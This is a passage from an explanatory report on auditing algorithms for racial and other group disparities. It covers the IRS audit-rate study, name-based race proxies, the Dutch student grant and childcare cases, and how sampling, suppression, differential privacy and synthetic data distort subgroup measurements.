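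The estimates are less reliable for some parts of the population. Among people who did not claim the EITC, the team could not confirm that the second condition held, and the true gap in North Carolina was slightly larger than the estimated maximum. The condition also appeared to fail for married couples who claimed the credit on a joint return.

About a fifth of the disparity arises because Black taxpayers are more likely to claim the EITC, and the IRS audits EITC claimants more often than other taxpayers. Most of the disparity arises among EITC claimants, where the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.4 times the rate of others. For unmarried men who claimed dependants, the gap in audit rates was more than 4 percentage points.

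The IRS had not used race to select returns for audit. A program that applies rules and risk scores selected about three quarters of the audited EITC returns, without human review. Elzayn and colleagues used the random audits to simulate other ways of selecting returns, and concluded that much of the disparity came from the IRS's choice of target. Its main program for EITC returns targeted wrongly claimed credits. A simulated program with the same target selected Black claimants more often than others, but selected them less often than others when it targeted the total amount of underreported tax, because the claimants who hid the most business income were disproportionately not Black. Audits of business income cost more each, but they would also have detected more unpaid tax.

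The study prompted changes at the IRS. An earlier version was public by May 2023, when the IRS commissioner, Danny Werfel, wrote to Senator Ron Wyden that the agency was "deeply concerned". In September Werfel (2023) told Congress that internal work by the IRS and the Treasury had confirmed the general findings. He said the IRS would substantially reduce the number of postal audits focused on the EITC and similar credits, had changed how its risk scores used information about where children live, and was testing two new ways of selecting cases. A year later, a Treasury advisory body, the Audit Disparities Fairness Tax Administration Subcommittee (2024), reported that in one stream of cases the IRS no longer selected a fixed number but picked the most productive ones as the tax season went on.

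It is less clear whether the disparity has shrunk. The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration found in *The IRS Reduced Earned Income Tax Credit Examinations in Fiscal Year 2024* (2025) that the IRS was auditing fewer EITC returns but did not yet have results from its efforts and still needed to define its process for reducing racial disparity. Auditing fewer claimants should narrow the overall gap in percentage points, but would not by itself change the ratio of audit rates between Black and other claimants.

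### Error rates in small and mixed groups

BISG's overall accuracy looks fairly high, but overall accuracy mostly reflects how well a proxy does on the largest group. *STRATA* (2025), which proposes a rival method, reports that studies often find accuracy in the low to mid 80s and that BISG misclassified 15.1% of people in Florida's voter records.

The lender with 10,000 applicants approved 60% of the 9,000 people in group A and 45% of the 1,000 in group B. Suppose a proxy mislabels 5% of group A and 40% of group B, and that these errors are unrelated to the lender's decisions. The proxy is right for 91.5% of applicants, but 450 of the 1,050 people it labels as group B belong to group A. The measured approval rates are therefore 59.3% for group A and 51.4% for group B, a gap of about 8 points instead of 15.

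Citing work by Greenwald and colleagues, *STRATA* describes the same effect in regression analyses, where each estimated group effect becomes a mixture of the true ones and minorities' results move towards the majority's. This counteracts the exaggeration that Chen and colleagues found, so an auditor who assigns people to their most likely group may not know which effect is stronger.

Weighting can't detect disparities for a group that the proxies don't distinguish from everyone else. If 1% of the people in every area belong to a group whose surnames are the same as everyone else's, each applicant gets a 1% probability of belonging to it. The group's estimated approval rate then equals the overall rate, and the measured disparity is zero whatever the lender does. Many legally protected groups, including disabled people and gay people, are in roughly this position.

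In the most recent test, *Gendered Misclassification from Surname-Based Race Imputation* (Dasanaike, 2026) compared race estimates with self-reported race in the voter files of six US states. The estimates were less accurate for Asian and Hispanic women than for men of the same groups, especially for women who shared a surname with a partner of another race. These women also differ politically from other women of their race, so the errors distort comparisons as well as head counts. Using the race estimates nearly doubled the apparent gap in party support between Asian men and women.

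In North Carolina, using maiden names instead of married names raised accuracy up to fourfold for women who married someone of another race. Dasanaike also shows mathematically that the bias is largest where a group is small. The study is about voting, but a lender's file also contains married names, so an audit that analyzed Asian women separately would have the same problem.

The census categories behind a proxy may not match how people of mixed ancestry describe themselves or how others treat them. Elzayn and colleagues counted everyone who reported more than one race as non-Black, because their name tables did, and did the same for Hispanic people. If the IRS audited people who are partly Black more often than average, this choice would have raised the non-Black audit rate and made the measured gap smaller.

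### Group totals from a statistics office

In the Netherlands, auditors measured an ethnic disparity without estimating anyone's ethnicity. Between 2012 and 2023, the education agency DUO checked whether students who received a higher grant for living away from their parents actually did. A simple rule gave each student a risk score from 0 to 180 based on three factors, with higher scores for vocational education, younger age and a shorter distance to the parents' address. DUO classed a score of 60 or more as high risk, and staff used the risk classes to decide whom to investigate.

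DUO had no data on ethnicity. After people raised concerns about bias, it asked the national statistics office, Statistics Netherlands, for totals by country of birth and origin. The office holds this information for the whole population. It calculated the totals in its own secure environment, rounded each count to the nearest ten and withheld results for groups of fewer than ten people. The non-profit Algorithm Audit used the totals to compare students with a non-European migration background to other students, and found that the rule disadvantaged the first group. In 2024 the education minister apologised for indirect discrimination and announced €61 million in compensation. The rule had scored more than 350,000 students, and the problem had gone unnoticed for over ten years.

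*Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm Using an Unsupervised Bias Detection Tool* (Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) describes how the totals matched the categories used in the risk profiling rule. Four types of education, five age bands and eight distance bands make 160 combinations, and Statistics Netherlands could supply the share of students with a non-European background in each one.

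These totals suited the problem unusually well because two students with the same education, age band and distance band got the same score whatever their background. The condition that Chen and colleagues identified therefore holds by construction, and weighting the scores by the group shares gives the right answer, apart from rounding and withheld cells. This works for a rule with three inputs, but a credit model with 200 inputs would split applicants into so many combinations that nearly every cell would contain fewer than ten people. The totals also could not show whether DUO's staff treated students with the same score differently when choosing whom to visit.

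### Looking for badly served groups without labels

Most auditors have no statistics office to call on. Holstege and colleagues, several of whom work for Algorithm Audit, therefore used the Dutch case to test a method that needs no group labels at all. The method takes the system's inputs and decisions and looks for clusters of similar people whom the system treats differently from the rest:

1. Put everyone in one cluster, and choose a measure of treatment, here whether the rule classed a student as high risk.
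2. Find the cluster in which this measure varies most.
3. Split it in two by grouping people with similar characteristics.
4. Repeat until any further split would create a cluster below a minimum size.
5. Test on fresh data whether the clusters really differ.

The last step is necessary because the program searches for extremes, and in a large enough file some cluster will look badly treated by chance. Testing that cluster on the same data can't confirm that the disparity is real. Holstege and colleagues held back 20% of the records for the test and applied a stricter standard of proof to allow for the number of clusters they compared.

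They ran the program on 214,599 students from 2014, leaving out 34,050 whose risk was unknown, for example because the distance to their parents was missing. The program produced three clusters. They used the totals from Statistics Netherlands only after the clustering, to estimate the backgrounds of the students in each cluster.

| Cluster | Students | Classed as high risk | Estimated share with a non-European background |
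|---|---|---|---|
| University students, mostly living far from their parents | 56,354 | 3% | 10% |
| Mostly students in higher professional education | 123,203 | 19% | 17% |
| More often vocational students, living closer to their parents | 35,042 | 50% | 41% |

The cluster the rule treated worst also had the highest estimated share of students from a non-European background. Weighting the table's figures suggests the rule classed about 28% of all students from that background as high risk, compared with 18% of other students. This estimate is rough because it assumes the rule treated both groups alike within each cluster.

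The result is encouraging, but the test was easy. The program grouped students by the same three characteristics that the rule used, so its groups were likely to reproduce the rule in some form. Investigators had also already found the disparity. A harder test would use a complex model with a disparity that nobody knows about yet.

An auditor has to connect even a correct cluster to a protected group before it can count as evidence of discrimination, which requires group labels, totals or at least a proxy. Without the totals, the auditors would have learned only that DUO's rule gave high scores to vocational students who lived near their parents, which was already clear from the rule. Discrimination law protects people on grounds such as ethnicity, sex and religion, but not vocational education. In the Dutch case, only 41% of the worst-treated cluster had a non-European background.

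The higher scores might also have been accurate. Holstege and colleagues compared how often the rule flagged each cluster, not how often it was right, because DUO had established the truth for only 3,179 students. EU law also allows a practice that puts one group at a disadvantage if it has a legitimate aim and the means are appropriate and necessary. Clustering cannot establish whether a practice meets these conditions, so Holstege and colleagues describe the tool as a starting point for assessment by human experts.

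This method can also miss small groups. The researchers tried minimum cluster sizes from 5,000 to 30,000 students, so a badly treated community of 2,000 would have been averaged in with thousands of others. A lower minimum would let smaller groups appear, but it would also mean more comparisons and weaker evidence for each.

### Whether inferring ethnicity is itself an intrusion

People often have reasons for not stating their ethnicity. Kallus and colleagues note that American health insurers lack this data partly because patients fear discrimination if they reveal it. An auditor who infers people's ethnicity from their names overrides that choice. The guess may be wrong, and the person will probably never learn of it or be able to correct it. If the guess is right, the auditee now has a list of people's ethnicities that it could misuse, one of the dangers that restrictions on sensitive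 data are meant to prevent. The companies that Andrus and colleagues interviewed had similar concerns.

Defenders of the method can argue that an audit needs only group rates, so it doesn't have to label individuals. Weighting never assigns anyone to a group, and the auditor can delete the probabilities after the calculation. This argument is reasonable for most people in the tax study, whose probabilities left their race uncertain. It is weaker for the 4.4% whose estimated probability of being Black was 90% or more, because a probability that high, attached to a taxpayer's name, effectively labels that person as Black.

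Separating the work protects privacy better. In the tax study, Treasury economists handled the names and passed only anonymised results to the rest of the team. They also matched the voter records behind a firewall and left out party and voting information. Meta and LinkedIn have gone further by using encrypted versions of proxy methods. The Dutch approach avoids guessing about individuals, but it depends on a state that already records everyone's origins, which some people will find more troubling than a guess based on a surname.

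The other reply is that failing to check for disparities can also harm people. The IRS did not know anyone's race, and it audited Black taxpayers at about three to five times the rate of others for years before outside researchers estimated the difference. The missing data protected the privacy of the same people who were audited more often. This seems a good reason to infer group membership when the decisions are serious and the agency can keep the probabilities from the staff who make them, but it is a poor reason to let every lender keep a permanent record of guessed ethnicities.

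When a proxy such as a name or address identifies people's group more reliably, an auditor can report a narrower range for the disparity. But the auditor also learns more about people who never agreed to disclose their group.

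## What minimised, anonymised and noisy data do to subgroup measurements

An auditee that holds group labels may still refuse to hand over its full records. It can instead send a sample, withhold results for small groups, add random noise to its counts, or replace the real records with artificial ones. All four protect the people in the records, but they damage an audit differently, and an auditor can correct for some kinds of damage much better than others.

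### Smaller samples

Suppose the lender, citing data minimisation, gives the auditor a random 10% of its 10,000 records. The sample contains about 900 people from group A and 100 from group B. On average the gap in approval rates will still be 15 points, but each random sample gives a somewhat different figure. The usual measure of this uncertainty is the 95% margin, the distance from the estimate within which the true value lies in about 95 samples out of 100:

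margin = 1.96 × √[ *p*A(1 − *p*A)/*n*A + *p*B(1 − *p*B)/*n*B ]

Here *p* is a group's approval rate and *n* is the number of its members in the sample. The same formula works for true positive rates if *n* counts only the people who would have repaid.

| Sample | Records from A | Records from B | Margin on the 15-point approval gap | Margin on the 10-point gap in true positive rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
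| Random 10% | 900 | 100 | 10 points | 12 points |
| Random 2% | 180 | 20 | 23 points | 27 points |
| 1,000 records, half from each group | 500 | 500 | 6 points | 7 points |

With the 10% sample, the auditor can show that the lender approves group B less often, but with the 2% sample, the auditor can't distinguish the gap from zero. Even the 10% sample is too small to show the gap in true positive rates, the clearest grievance in the example, because it contains only about 60 people from group B who would have repaid.

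About 90% of the uncertainty in the 10% sample comes from group B's 100 records, so adding more people from group A would hardly help. Drawing half the sample from each group would reduce the uncertainty without exposing more people in total. But the lender would need group labels to draw that sample, and would have to share half of group B's records instead of a tenth.

Zaccour and colleagues point out that the GDPR's minimisation principle requires data to be "adequate" for its purpose as well as limited to what is necessary. On that reading, a lender that sends the 2% sample complies no better than one that sends 1,000 well-chosen records, because it exposes 200 people's data for an audit that can't answer the question.

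### Small-group suppression

Small-group suppression means withholding any result based on fewer people than a set minimum. In the Dutch student grant case, Statistics Netherlands used a minimum of ten, and companies that publish statistics on chatbot use apply similar rules. They do this because a published count of one or two can reveal something about a person whom a neighbour or colleague could recognise.

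Combined categories disappear first because every added characteristic divides the group again. Suppose half of the lender's applicants are women, a tenth are over 60 and a tenth are disabled, and these characteristics are unrelated. Group B then contains 500 women, 50 women over 60 and 5 disabled women over 60, while group A contains 45 disabled women over 60. If the lender only publishes figures for categories with at least ten people, it publishes this last figure for group A but withholds it for group B.

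If the minimum applies to every count, the auditor loses error rates before approval rates. The lender mistakenly approved 30 people in group B. If the lender splits the group into five equal age bands, each band has about 200 applicants and 90 approvals, but only about 6 mistaken approvals, which is below the minimum. The auditor can then compare approval rates by age but can't calculate a false positive rate for any band.

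The lender may also have to withhold figures that are above the minimum. If it published a total of 50 disabled women over 60 and a count of 45 for group A, anyone could subtract to find the withheld count of 5. Merging small categories avoids the problem but can hide a badly treated community inside a larger one, as with the two communities of 500 that had approval rates of 60% and 30%.

When a cell is suppressed, the auditor learns only that the group is small. The auditor can't correct for the suppression statistically, because the withheld value could be anything from perfect parity to total exclusion.

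### Adding noise to counts

Differential privacy offers an alternative to withholding small counts. The publisher adds random noise to every count, so that the result barely depends on any one person's record. Formally, a randomised method *M* is differentially private if, for any two datasets *D* and *D′* that differ in one person's record, and any set of results *S*:

P[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε × P[*M*(*D′*) ∈ *S*]

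Epsilon (ε) is the privacy budget. At an epsilon of 0.1, including someone's record can make any result at most about 10% more likely. At an epsilon of 1, it can make a result up to about 2.7 times as likely, and at 10, up to about 22,000 times as likely, which is a very weak formal guarantee.

The usual method for counts is to add noise from a Laplace distribution, which is symmetric around zero. Adding or removing one person changes a count by at most 1, so the noise has a scale of 1/ε and a standard deviation of √2/ε. When ε is 0.1, the standard deviation is about 14.

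Noise of that size matters little for the lender's 450 approvals in group B, which might be published as 436 or 464, but it makes the count for a subgroup with 9 approvals unusable. The published count for that subgroup would be negative one time in five, and if the publisher replaced negative counts with zero, the average published figure would be about 11 instead of 9.

Auditors usually care more about rates than counts. The next table shows the typical error (one standard deviation) in a group's approval rate when the true rate is 45% and the lender adds noise to each of the four counts in the confusion matrix. The last column gives the ordinary sampling error for a group of that size.

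| People in the group | Error from noise, ε = 0.1 | Error from noise, ε = 1 | Sampling error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.4 points | 0.1 points | 1.6 points |
| 100 | 14 points | 1.4 points | 5 points |
| 20 | No usable figure | 7 points | 11 points |

Halving a group's size doubles the error from noise but raises the sampling error by only about 40%. Noise therefore matters little for large groups but quickly becomes the main source of error as groups shrink. At an epsilon of 0.1, noise causes more error than sampling in any group of fewer than about 800 people.

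Privacy losses also add up across releases. An auditor who could request the same count a hundred times could average the noise away, so each release about the same people uses up part of a privacy budget. If the lender has a total epsilon of 0.1 and divides it equally among ten separate breakdowns by ethnicity, age, sex and their combinations, each gets 0.01, and the typical error in a count rises from 14 to 141. An auditor looking for disparities in combined groups needs many breakdowns of small counts, so the noise is large relative to the counts.

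Noise has an advantage over suppression because its size is known. *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads* (2021) criticises advertising platforms for using ad hoc privacy techniques, which distort auditors' statistical tests and often fail to protect privacy. It recommends methods such as differential privacy, because an auditor can work out precisely how they affect the statistics.

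To do that, an auditor has to know epsilon, and not every auditee discloses it. Meta adds noise to the figures that an outside auditor uses to check its system for reducing discrimination in ad delivery. According to *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025), Meta has not given the auditor its epsilon or published it in the system's documentation. Because the noise level is undisclosed, Meta can also attribute any deviation that outsiders find to noise instead of bias.

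### The Oxford simulations

Zaccour and colleagues simulated audits on two public datasets. One covers 25,835 people released on parole in the US state of Georgia between 2013 and 2015, and the model predicts who will reoffend within three years. The other covers 221,702 people on low incomes in New York State, and the model predicts who has public health insurance. They checked both models for racial disparities. The parole data contain 14,847 Black and 10,988 White people, while the insurance data are less balanced, with 45,515 Black or Native American people and 176,187 White people.

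The team trained each model on 70% of the records and kept 30% for the audit. They audited all the reserved records to get a baseline, with a 95% interval around each disparity, and repeated this for 100 random splits of the data. Both models showed fairly small disparities, so the team also created a high-disparity version of each case by reassigning 95% of the people with positive predictions to the disadvantaged group.

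They then gave the simulated auditor less to work with, in one of three forms:

- *Matrices only*: a confusion matrix for each group.
- *Records with predictions*: individual records with true outcomes and group labels, plus the model's predictions or the ability to query it.
- *Records without predictions*: the same records but no access to the model. The auditor knows what type of model it is and how the developer configured it, trains a replica on 70% of the records and audits the replica on the rest.

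The five kinds of data loss were smaller samples, missing features (the model's inputs, such as age or previous convictions), values missing only for the disadvantaged group, differentially private noise, and synthetic records. The researchers applied the noise only to the matrices and tested missing features, missing values and synthetic records only on individual records.

Each audit was judged on two criteria. The first was whether the auditor would draw the right conclusion, rather than finding a disparity that did not exist, missing a real one, or misidentifying the disadvantaged group. The second was the share of estimates that fell inside the baseline interval. The table gives that share for matrices and for records with predictions, averaged over both datasets, both levels of disparity and three disparity measures.

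| What the auditor received | Estimates inside the baseline interval |
|---|---|
| Noisy matrices from the full audit set, ε = 0.1 | 95% |
| Noisy matrices from 1,000 records, ε = 0.1 | 18% |
| 30% of the records | 68% |
| 3% of the records | 22% |
| All records, without the least important feature | 60% |
| All records, without the six least important features | 26% |
| All records, with 1% of key values missing for the disadvantaged group | 72% |
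| All records, with 20% of key values missing for the disadvantaged group | 6% |
| Synthetic records | 4% to 9%, depending on the generator |

### Why an estimate outside the interval may still be right

Zaccour and colleagues found that noise and smaller samples seldom led auditors to the wrong conclusion, although some of these shares look very bad. The baseline interval is narrow because it comes from thousands of records, so an estimate can easily fall outside it and still lead to the right conclusion.

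If the auditor uses all 10,000 of the lender's applicants as the baseline, the 15-point gap has a margin of error of about 3 points, or an interval of roughly 12 to 18. More than half of all 10% samples would give an estimate outside that range, but only about one in 500 would show group B ahead, because the estimate would have to be off by more than 15 points. An auditor who reports a gap of 10 or 20 points has the size wrong but has correctly found that the lender approves group B less often.

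This protection depends on the size of the true gap. If the gap were 3 points instead of 15, about 28% of samples containing 10% of the records would show the wrong group ahead. In the simulations, when the true statistical parity difference was −0.07 (a gap of 7 percentage points), more than 10% of samples of 1,000 records and 25% of samples of 500 gave a positive value. In the parole case, an auditor with such a sample would conclude that the model slightly disadvantaged White people when it actually disadvantaged Black people.

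The sampling formula alone predicts lower rates, roughly 1% for 1,000 records and 5% for 500. Much of the difference is probably because the simulations also retrained the model for every split and resampled the audit data. An auditor examining a single fixed model may get somewhat lower rates than the simulations did.

The minimum epsilon for noisy matrices depended on the number of records. Auditors got reliable results at an epsilon of 0.05 with more than 5,000 records, but needed about 0.5 with 1,000. Above that level, they were very unlikely to misinterpret the result. Zaccour and colleagues therefore recommend that organisations publish noisy confusion matrices by default, as a minimum, together with the sample size and epsilon. They don't regard the matrices as a replacement for individual records, because an auditor can't use a matrix to investigate why a disparity exists or to examine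 groups that nobody tabulated.

Zaccour and colleagues also cite a study of social media platforms by Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, *Having your Privacy Cake and Eating it Too* (2023). It found that differential privacy did not greatly reduce auditors' statistical confidence, provided they used a larger audience and represented demographic groups equally. An auditor who buys test adverts and chooses who is eligible to see them can realistically meet both conditions, but an auditor of past loan decisions can't enlarge group B beyond the 1,000 people who applied.

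The simulations compared only two large groups at a time. Zaccour and colleagues estimate that an auditor needs at least several hundred records per group even when the data are otherwise perfect. They expect audits of combined groups to need more detailed data and to suffer more from strict privacy budgets, although people in those groups may need privacy most.

### Missing features and missing values

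Missing information is more dangerous than noise because it biases the result in one direction, and collecting more records of the same kind does not remove the bias. When important features were missing in the high-disparity cases, the measured value shrank towards zero, sometimes enough for the auditor to miss the disparity.

This happens because the auditor is no longer testing the decisions the system actually made. Suppose the lender's model relies heavily on length of employment, and group B's applicants tend to have shorter employment histories. If the lender deletes this field and the auditor queries the model with the remaining data, the model will score the two groups more alike than it did in the real decisions. To avoid this, an auditee that wants to minimise data should run the model on the complete records and store the predictions in the file before deleting any inputs.

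How many features an auditee can safely remove depends on the model. Estimates for the parole data became unreliable after five to seven of the less important features, out of 18, were removed, but estimates for the insurance data became unreliable after only two or three were. An auditor can check a file's size and look for blank fields, but often doesn't know which features the model uses and so may not notice that one is missing.

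Missing values are a particular problem when one group has more of them. The researchers deleted between 1% and 60% of the values in the five most important features, for the disadvantaged group only. The audit then overstated the disparity when the model treated the groups alike, and understated it when the disparity was large. An auditor who finds more missing values in one group therefore can't assume that the true disparity is at least as large as the measured one.

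Auditors who had to build a replica of the model did about as well as those who had its predictions when both had audit samples of the same size. But training the replica used 70% of their records, and in the parole case they would have needed about 160% more data to match the baseline reliably. Missing data also affected their estimates more. When 1% of the key values were missing for the disadvantaged group, only 25% of their estimates fell inside the baseline interval, compared with 72% for auditors with predictions.

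### Group totals in the Dutch childcare case

The best-known example of an audit based on group totals is the Dutch investigation of fraud checks on childcare allowances. Zaccour and colleagues describe it as a comparison between genders, but the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, which ran the investigation, reports in *Hadden de werkwijzen van de Belastingdienst/Toeslagen discriminerende effecten?* that it compared people of foreign and Dutch origin.

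The institute obtained data on everyone who received the allowance in 2014 or 2018, so most of its results have no sampling error. It calculated how many times as often the tax administration singled out people of foreign origin:

| Measure | 2014 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Selection by the risk classification model, an algorithm that scored applications | 8.39 | 5.74 |
| Selection by a rule for high allowances | 5.60 | 3.52 |
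| Investigation under a programme against organised fraud | 16.10 | Programme ended |
| Checks before the final award | 1.6 | 1.19 |
| Classification as "intent or gross negligence", which ruled out a personal repayment plan | 6.99 | 5.08 |

These are ratios of selection rates, so they don't show how many of the selected people had claimed too much. They were enough for the institute's purpose because, under European case law, a statistical difference creates a presumption of indirect discrimination if it is considerable, or smaller but persistent. The tax administration then has to prove in each individual case that it did not discriminate.

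A ratio of eight would still be detectable in very noisy data or a much smaller sample, but the ratio of 1.19 would not. The smaller ratio counted legally only because the institute found a difference in the same direction in both years. An agency that released a small sample, or applied a strict privacy budget to a small municipality, could have hidden that result while leaving the larger ones visible.

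### Synthetic data

Synthetic data are artificial records that statistically resemble real ones. A generator learns how the columns of a real file relate to each other, then uses those relationships to create new records. The auditor can freely analyse the resulting file, which looks like individual data, without seeing any real person's record. Some auditors already do this, and Algorithm Audit, the non-profit from the student grant case, offers a tool for producing synthetic data.

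A generator can reproduce every column correctly and still lose the relationship between two of them. In the lender's file, 10% of applicants belong to group B and the lender approved 58.5% of all applicants. If a generator learns both figures but not the link between them, it produces a file in which both groups have an approval rate of 58.5%. The 15-point gap between the groups disappears, but the file still passes a simple check against the published totals.

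Zaccour and colleagues tested four synthetic data generators, each trained on 7,500 real parole records or 20,000 real insurance records. PrivBayes, which has differential privacy built in, produced data that suggested parity regardless of the true disparity, at epsilon values of both 1 and 5. The other three (Gaussian Copula, CTGAN and CopulaGAN) preserved some difference between the low-disparity and high-disparity cases but understated the disparity. In the high-disparity cases, no generator's data gave estimates inside the baseline interval.

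Privacy noise can't be the whole explanation, because the team used three of the four generators without a privacy budget. PrivBayes did well on one measure in the low-disparity parole case, where more than 80% of its estimates of the gap in true positive rates fell inside the baseline interval. This is weak evidence that it preserves subgroup differences, because a generator whose data always show parity will also be right when the true gap is close to zero.

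These results help an organisation that wants to rely on Article 4a of the AI Act, since it has to show that synthetic data would not be sufficient. Synthetic records also can't replace the initial collection of ethnicity data, because a generator can't reproduce a link to ethnicity without real data on it.

### A proposal for auditing with synthetic data

In *P2NIA*, Garcia Bourrée, Lautraite and colleagues (2025) reach a more favourable conclusion about synthetic data. They start from a weakness of query-based audits. An auditor who doesn't know what the system's real users are like has to invent them or borrow them from elsewhere, and the measured disparity depends on that choice. They trained a model on California census data to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000, and audited it with data on people from other states. The true gap between men and women in California was 1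 percentage point, but the audits were wrong by 13 points on average.

Their solution, which they call P2NIA, needs the platform's cooperation:

1. The auditor names the group of interest and the number of records it needs.
2. The platform runs its model on real internal records and adds the predictions to them.
3. The platform scrambles these records, or trains a generator on them, with differential privacy.
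4. It produces the requested number of records.
5. It sends them to the auditor.
6. The auditor calculates the disparity from them without ever querying the model.

The platform scrambles data with randomised response, which replaces some entries with random ones at a known rate. With an epsilon of 1 for a yes-or-no field, the recorded value is the true one 73% of the time. A group's approval rate of 45% would appear as about 48%, and the auditor, who knows the scrambling rate, can correct it back to 45%. But the correction more than doubles the margin of error, and scrambling group labels particularly distorts measurements of minorities. If the lender scrambled its labels at this rate, about 2,400 people from group A would appear under group B's label, alongside only 730 of its real members.

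The researchers generated synthetic data with two methods, MST and AIM, which measure selected tables of the real data with added noise and build artificial records to match the noisy measurements. In tests on two sets of US census data, with gender as the group of interest, audits with this synthetic data were considerably more accurate than audits with random queries. Audits with scrambled records did about as well as those with random queries or better.

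This seems to contradict the Oxford results because the two teams tested different things. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues told their generators to preserve the relationships between group, true outcome and prediction. A table of those three variables gives each group's confusion matrix, so the platform in effect sends noisy confusion matrices as individual records. The Oxford team also found that noisy confusion matrices work, but it describes no instruction to its generators to preserve these relationships, and they failed to do so on their own.

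The studies also used different baselines. Zaccour and colleagues compared synthetic data with an audit of the real records, while Garcia Bourrée and colleagues compared it mainly with a weak baseline, queries drawn uniformly at random from all possible values. Their main tests used an epsilon of 10, twice the highest value in the Oxford tests of PrivBayes. Accuracy fell at smaller epsilons, and MST and AIM became unstable at intermediate epsilons on the larger dataset. The claim that the method is unbiased strictly applies only to an infinitely large audit set.

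The two studies are therefore compatible. Synthetic data can show a disparity that the auditor has named in advance, if the platform preserves the relevant table. They are unreliable for finding a disparity that nobody anticipated, such as one in a combination of ethnicity and age that was not among the preserved tables. Auditors want individual records mainly to find such disparities. The auditor must also trust the platform, which makes the predictions and generates the data, because the auditor sees neither the real records nor the model.

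*Disparate Impact in Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) reports that a feature of AIM can make it stop early under a loose privacy budget (an epsilon of 10 or 100). In its tests, the resulting data were less useful and favoured one group more than data generated with a much stricter budget or with no privacy protection. Training a separate generator for each group reduced the inequality, but under strict privacy this produced worse data overall and disadvantaged the minority when group sizes were unequal. A platform therefore can't assume that a looser privacy budget will give the auditor better data.

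### When the model itself is trained with privacy

Developers can also use differential privacy while training a model, to stop it from revealing whose records it learned from. The noise then changes the model's decisions rather than what the auditor sees, so an auditor with perfect data may find a real disparity that the privacy protection helped to cause.

DP-SGD is the standard method for training neural networks with differential privacy. At each training step, every record in a random batch of the training data contributes a correction to the model's weights. DP-SGD caps the size of each record's correction and then adds random noise to the total. A small group contributes few corrections, so the noise can drown them out more easily. The cap also removes more from records that the model fits badly, because their corrections are larger.

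Bagdasaryan, Poursaeed and Shmatikov showed in 2019 that differentially private training reduces accuracy most for underrepresented groups. *Privacy Cost as Equity Input* (2026) builds on this result. *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks* (2026) mathematically derives three causes of this disparity in a simple network: differences in how informative each group's features are, the cap on corrections to the model during training, and unequal numbers of training records.

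*Auditing Fairness-Privacy Trade-offs* (Suleymanov, Novruzova and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect on subgroups defined by both group and true outcome. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each subgroup gained or lost when a private random forest replaced an ordinary one. A random forest is a model made of many decision trees. "Favourable" means the person's true outcome was the desirable one, such as not reoffending.

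| Dataset | Disadvantaged group, unfavourable | Privileged group, unfavourable | Disadvantaged group, favourable | Privileged group, favourable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial data | −25 | −1 | +2 | +2 |
| Health survey (race) | +2 | +5 | −25 | −33 |
| Bank marketing (age) | +4 | +2 | −40 | −35 |
| COMPAS (race) | +13 | +14 | −30 | −37 |

The artificial data fit the theory well. The subgroup that lost 25 points was by far the smallest, with about 50 of the 2,500 records, and the others barely changed. The real datasets fit less well. In both the privileged and the disadvantaged group, accuracy fell sharply for people with a favourable true outcome and rose slightly for people with an unfavourable one. The private models evidently predicted the unfavourable outcome more often for everyone. In lending, this would mean refusing many more people who would have repaid, in both group A and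 group B.

Suleymanov and colleagues also found that standard fairness measures often improved after private training, because accuracy fell in both groups and the gap between them narrowed. An auditor who reported only the gap would record this as progress. Publishing each group's error rates as well, ideally alongside the error rates of a non-private version of the model, would reveal the loss of accuracy.

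Small groups are also the most exposed without private training, so giving it up would not solve the problem for them. Suleymanov and colleagues found that membership inference attacks, which try to determine whether a particular person's record was in the training data, succeeded more often against small subgroups. In a small group, each record has more influence on what the model learns about that group, which makes the record easier to detect.

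Private training also makes audits harder. When Zaccour and colleagues audited private random forests, the baseline intervals around the disparities were wider than for ordinary models, so an auditor would need more records to reach the same certainty. In the high-disparity cases, missing features also distorted the results more at every privacy budget they tried. They advise auditors of such models to obtain every feature the model uses, including the unimportant ones that a data-minimising auditee would remove first.

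## Why auditors are refused access to models and systems

An auditor whose records are too sparse or noisy can instead send the system test cases or examine how it works inside. Auditees often refuse this too, usually giving one of three reasons: someone might steal or copy the model, the auditor would see trade secrets or personal data, or people would game the system once they knew its rules.

### Theft and trade secrets

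A model's weights are a file. Anyone with a copy can run the model without the developer's safeguards or retrain it to remove them, and the developer can't get the copy back. This is a good reason to keep weights off an auditor's own computers, but not to stop the auditor from studying them on the developer's.

Queries can also let an outsider copy a model. Suppose the lender's model is a weighted sum of 20 inputs plus a constant, and the lender tells applicants their exact scores. A rival could calculate all 21 unknown numbers (the 20 weights and the constant) from 21 well-chosen applications. If the lender only tells applicants whether their loan was approved, each answer reveals much less, and the rival would need far more applications to build an approximate copy.

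Large language models are harder to copy, but *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) cites studies in which researchers used query access to infer a model's characteristics, extract its training data or train other models on its answers. An audit adds to this risk mainly if it needs many more queries than the public sends, or more detailed answers than the public gets, such as exact scores.

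The objection about secrets covers more material, including source code, training data, internal test results and logs of what customers typed. Anthropic says it can't publish some commercially sensitive material, including information about computing power and training. But auditors can often study such material without publishing it, so a confidentiality agreement resolves much of this objection. Independent auditors have no agreement with the company they audit, which is one reason companies refuse them access more often than they refuse auditors they hire.

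### Gaming

Public bodies have less to fear from competitors, and tend to argue that people will evade a system if they know how it works. The Dutch government kept the risk model and indicators of SyRI (System Risk Indication) secret, saying that people could otherwise adjust their behaviour to avoid detection. SyRI combined personal data from several public bodies to flag people for investigation of benefit, tax or labour law fraud.

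In February 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled that the legislation behind SyRI violated the right to private life. The judges did not have the model or the indicators, so they could not verify how the system worked. They also saw a risk of discrimination, because the authorities had used SyRI in poorer "problem districts". The judges could not check whether the safeguards against that risk were adequate.

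The UK Home Office used an algorithm to help decide which engaged couples to investigate for a sham marriage. The Public Law Project, a legal charity, asked for the criteria, but the Home Office withheld them because it said people could use them to evade immigration controls. The charity obtained an internal equality assessment, which indicated that the tool flagged couples more often if one partner was Bulgarian, Greek, Romanian or Albanian. Without the criteria, outsiders could not find out which one caused this disparity.

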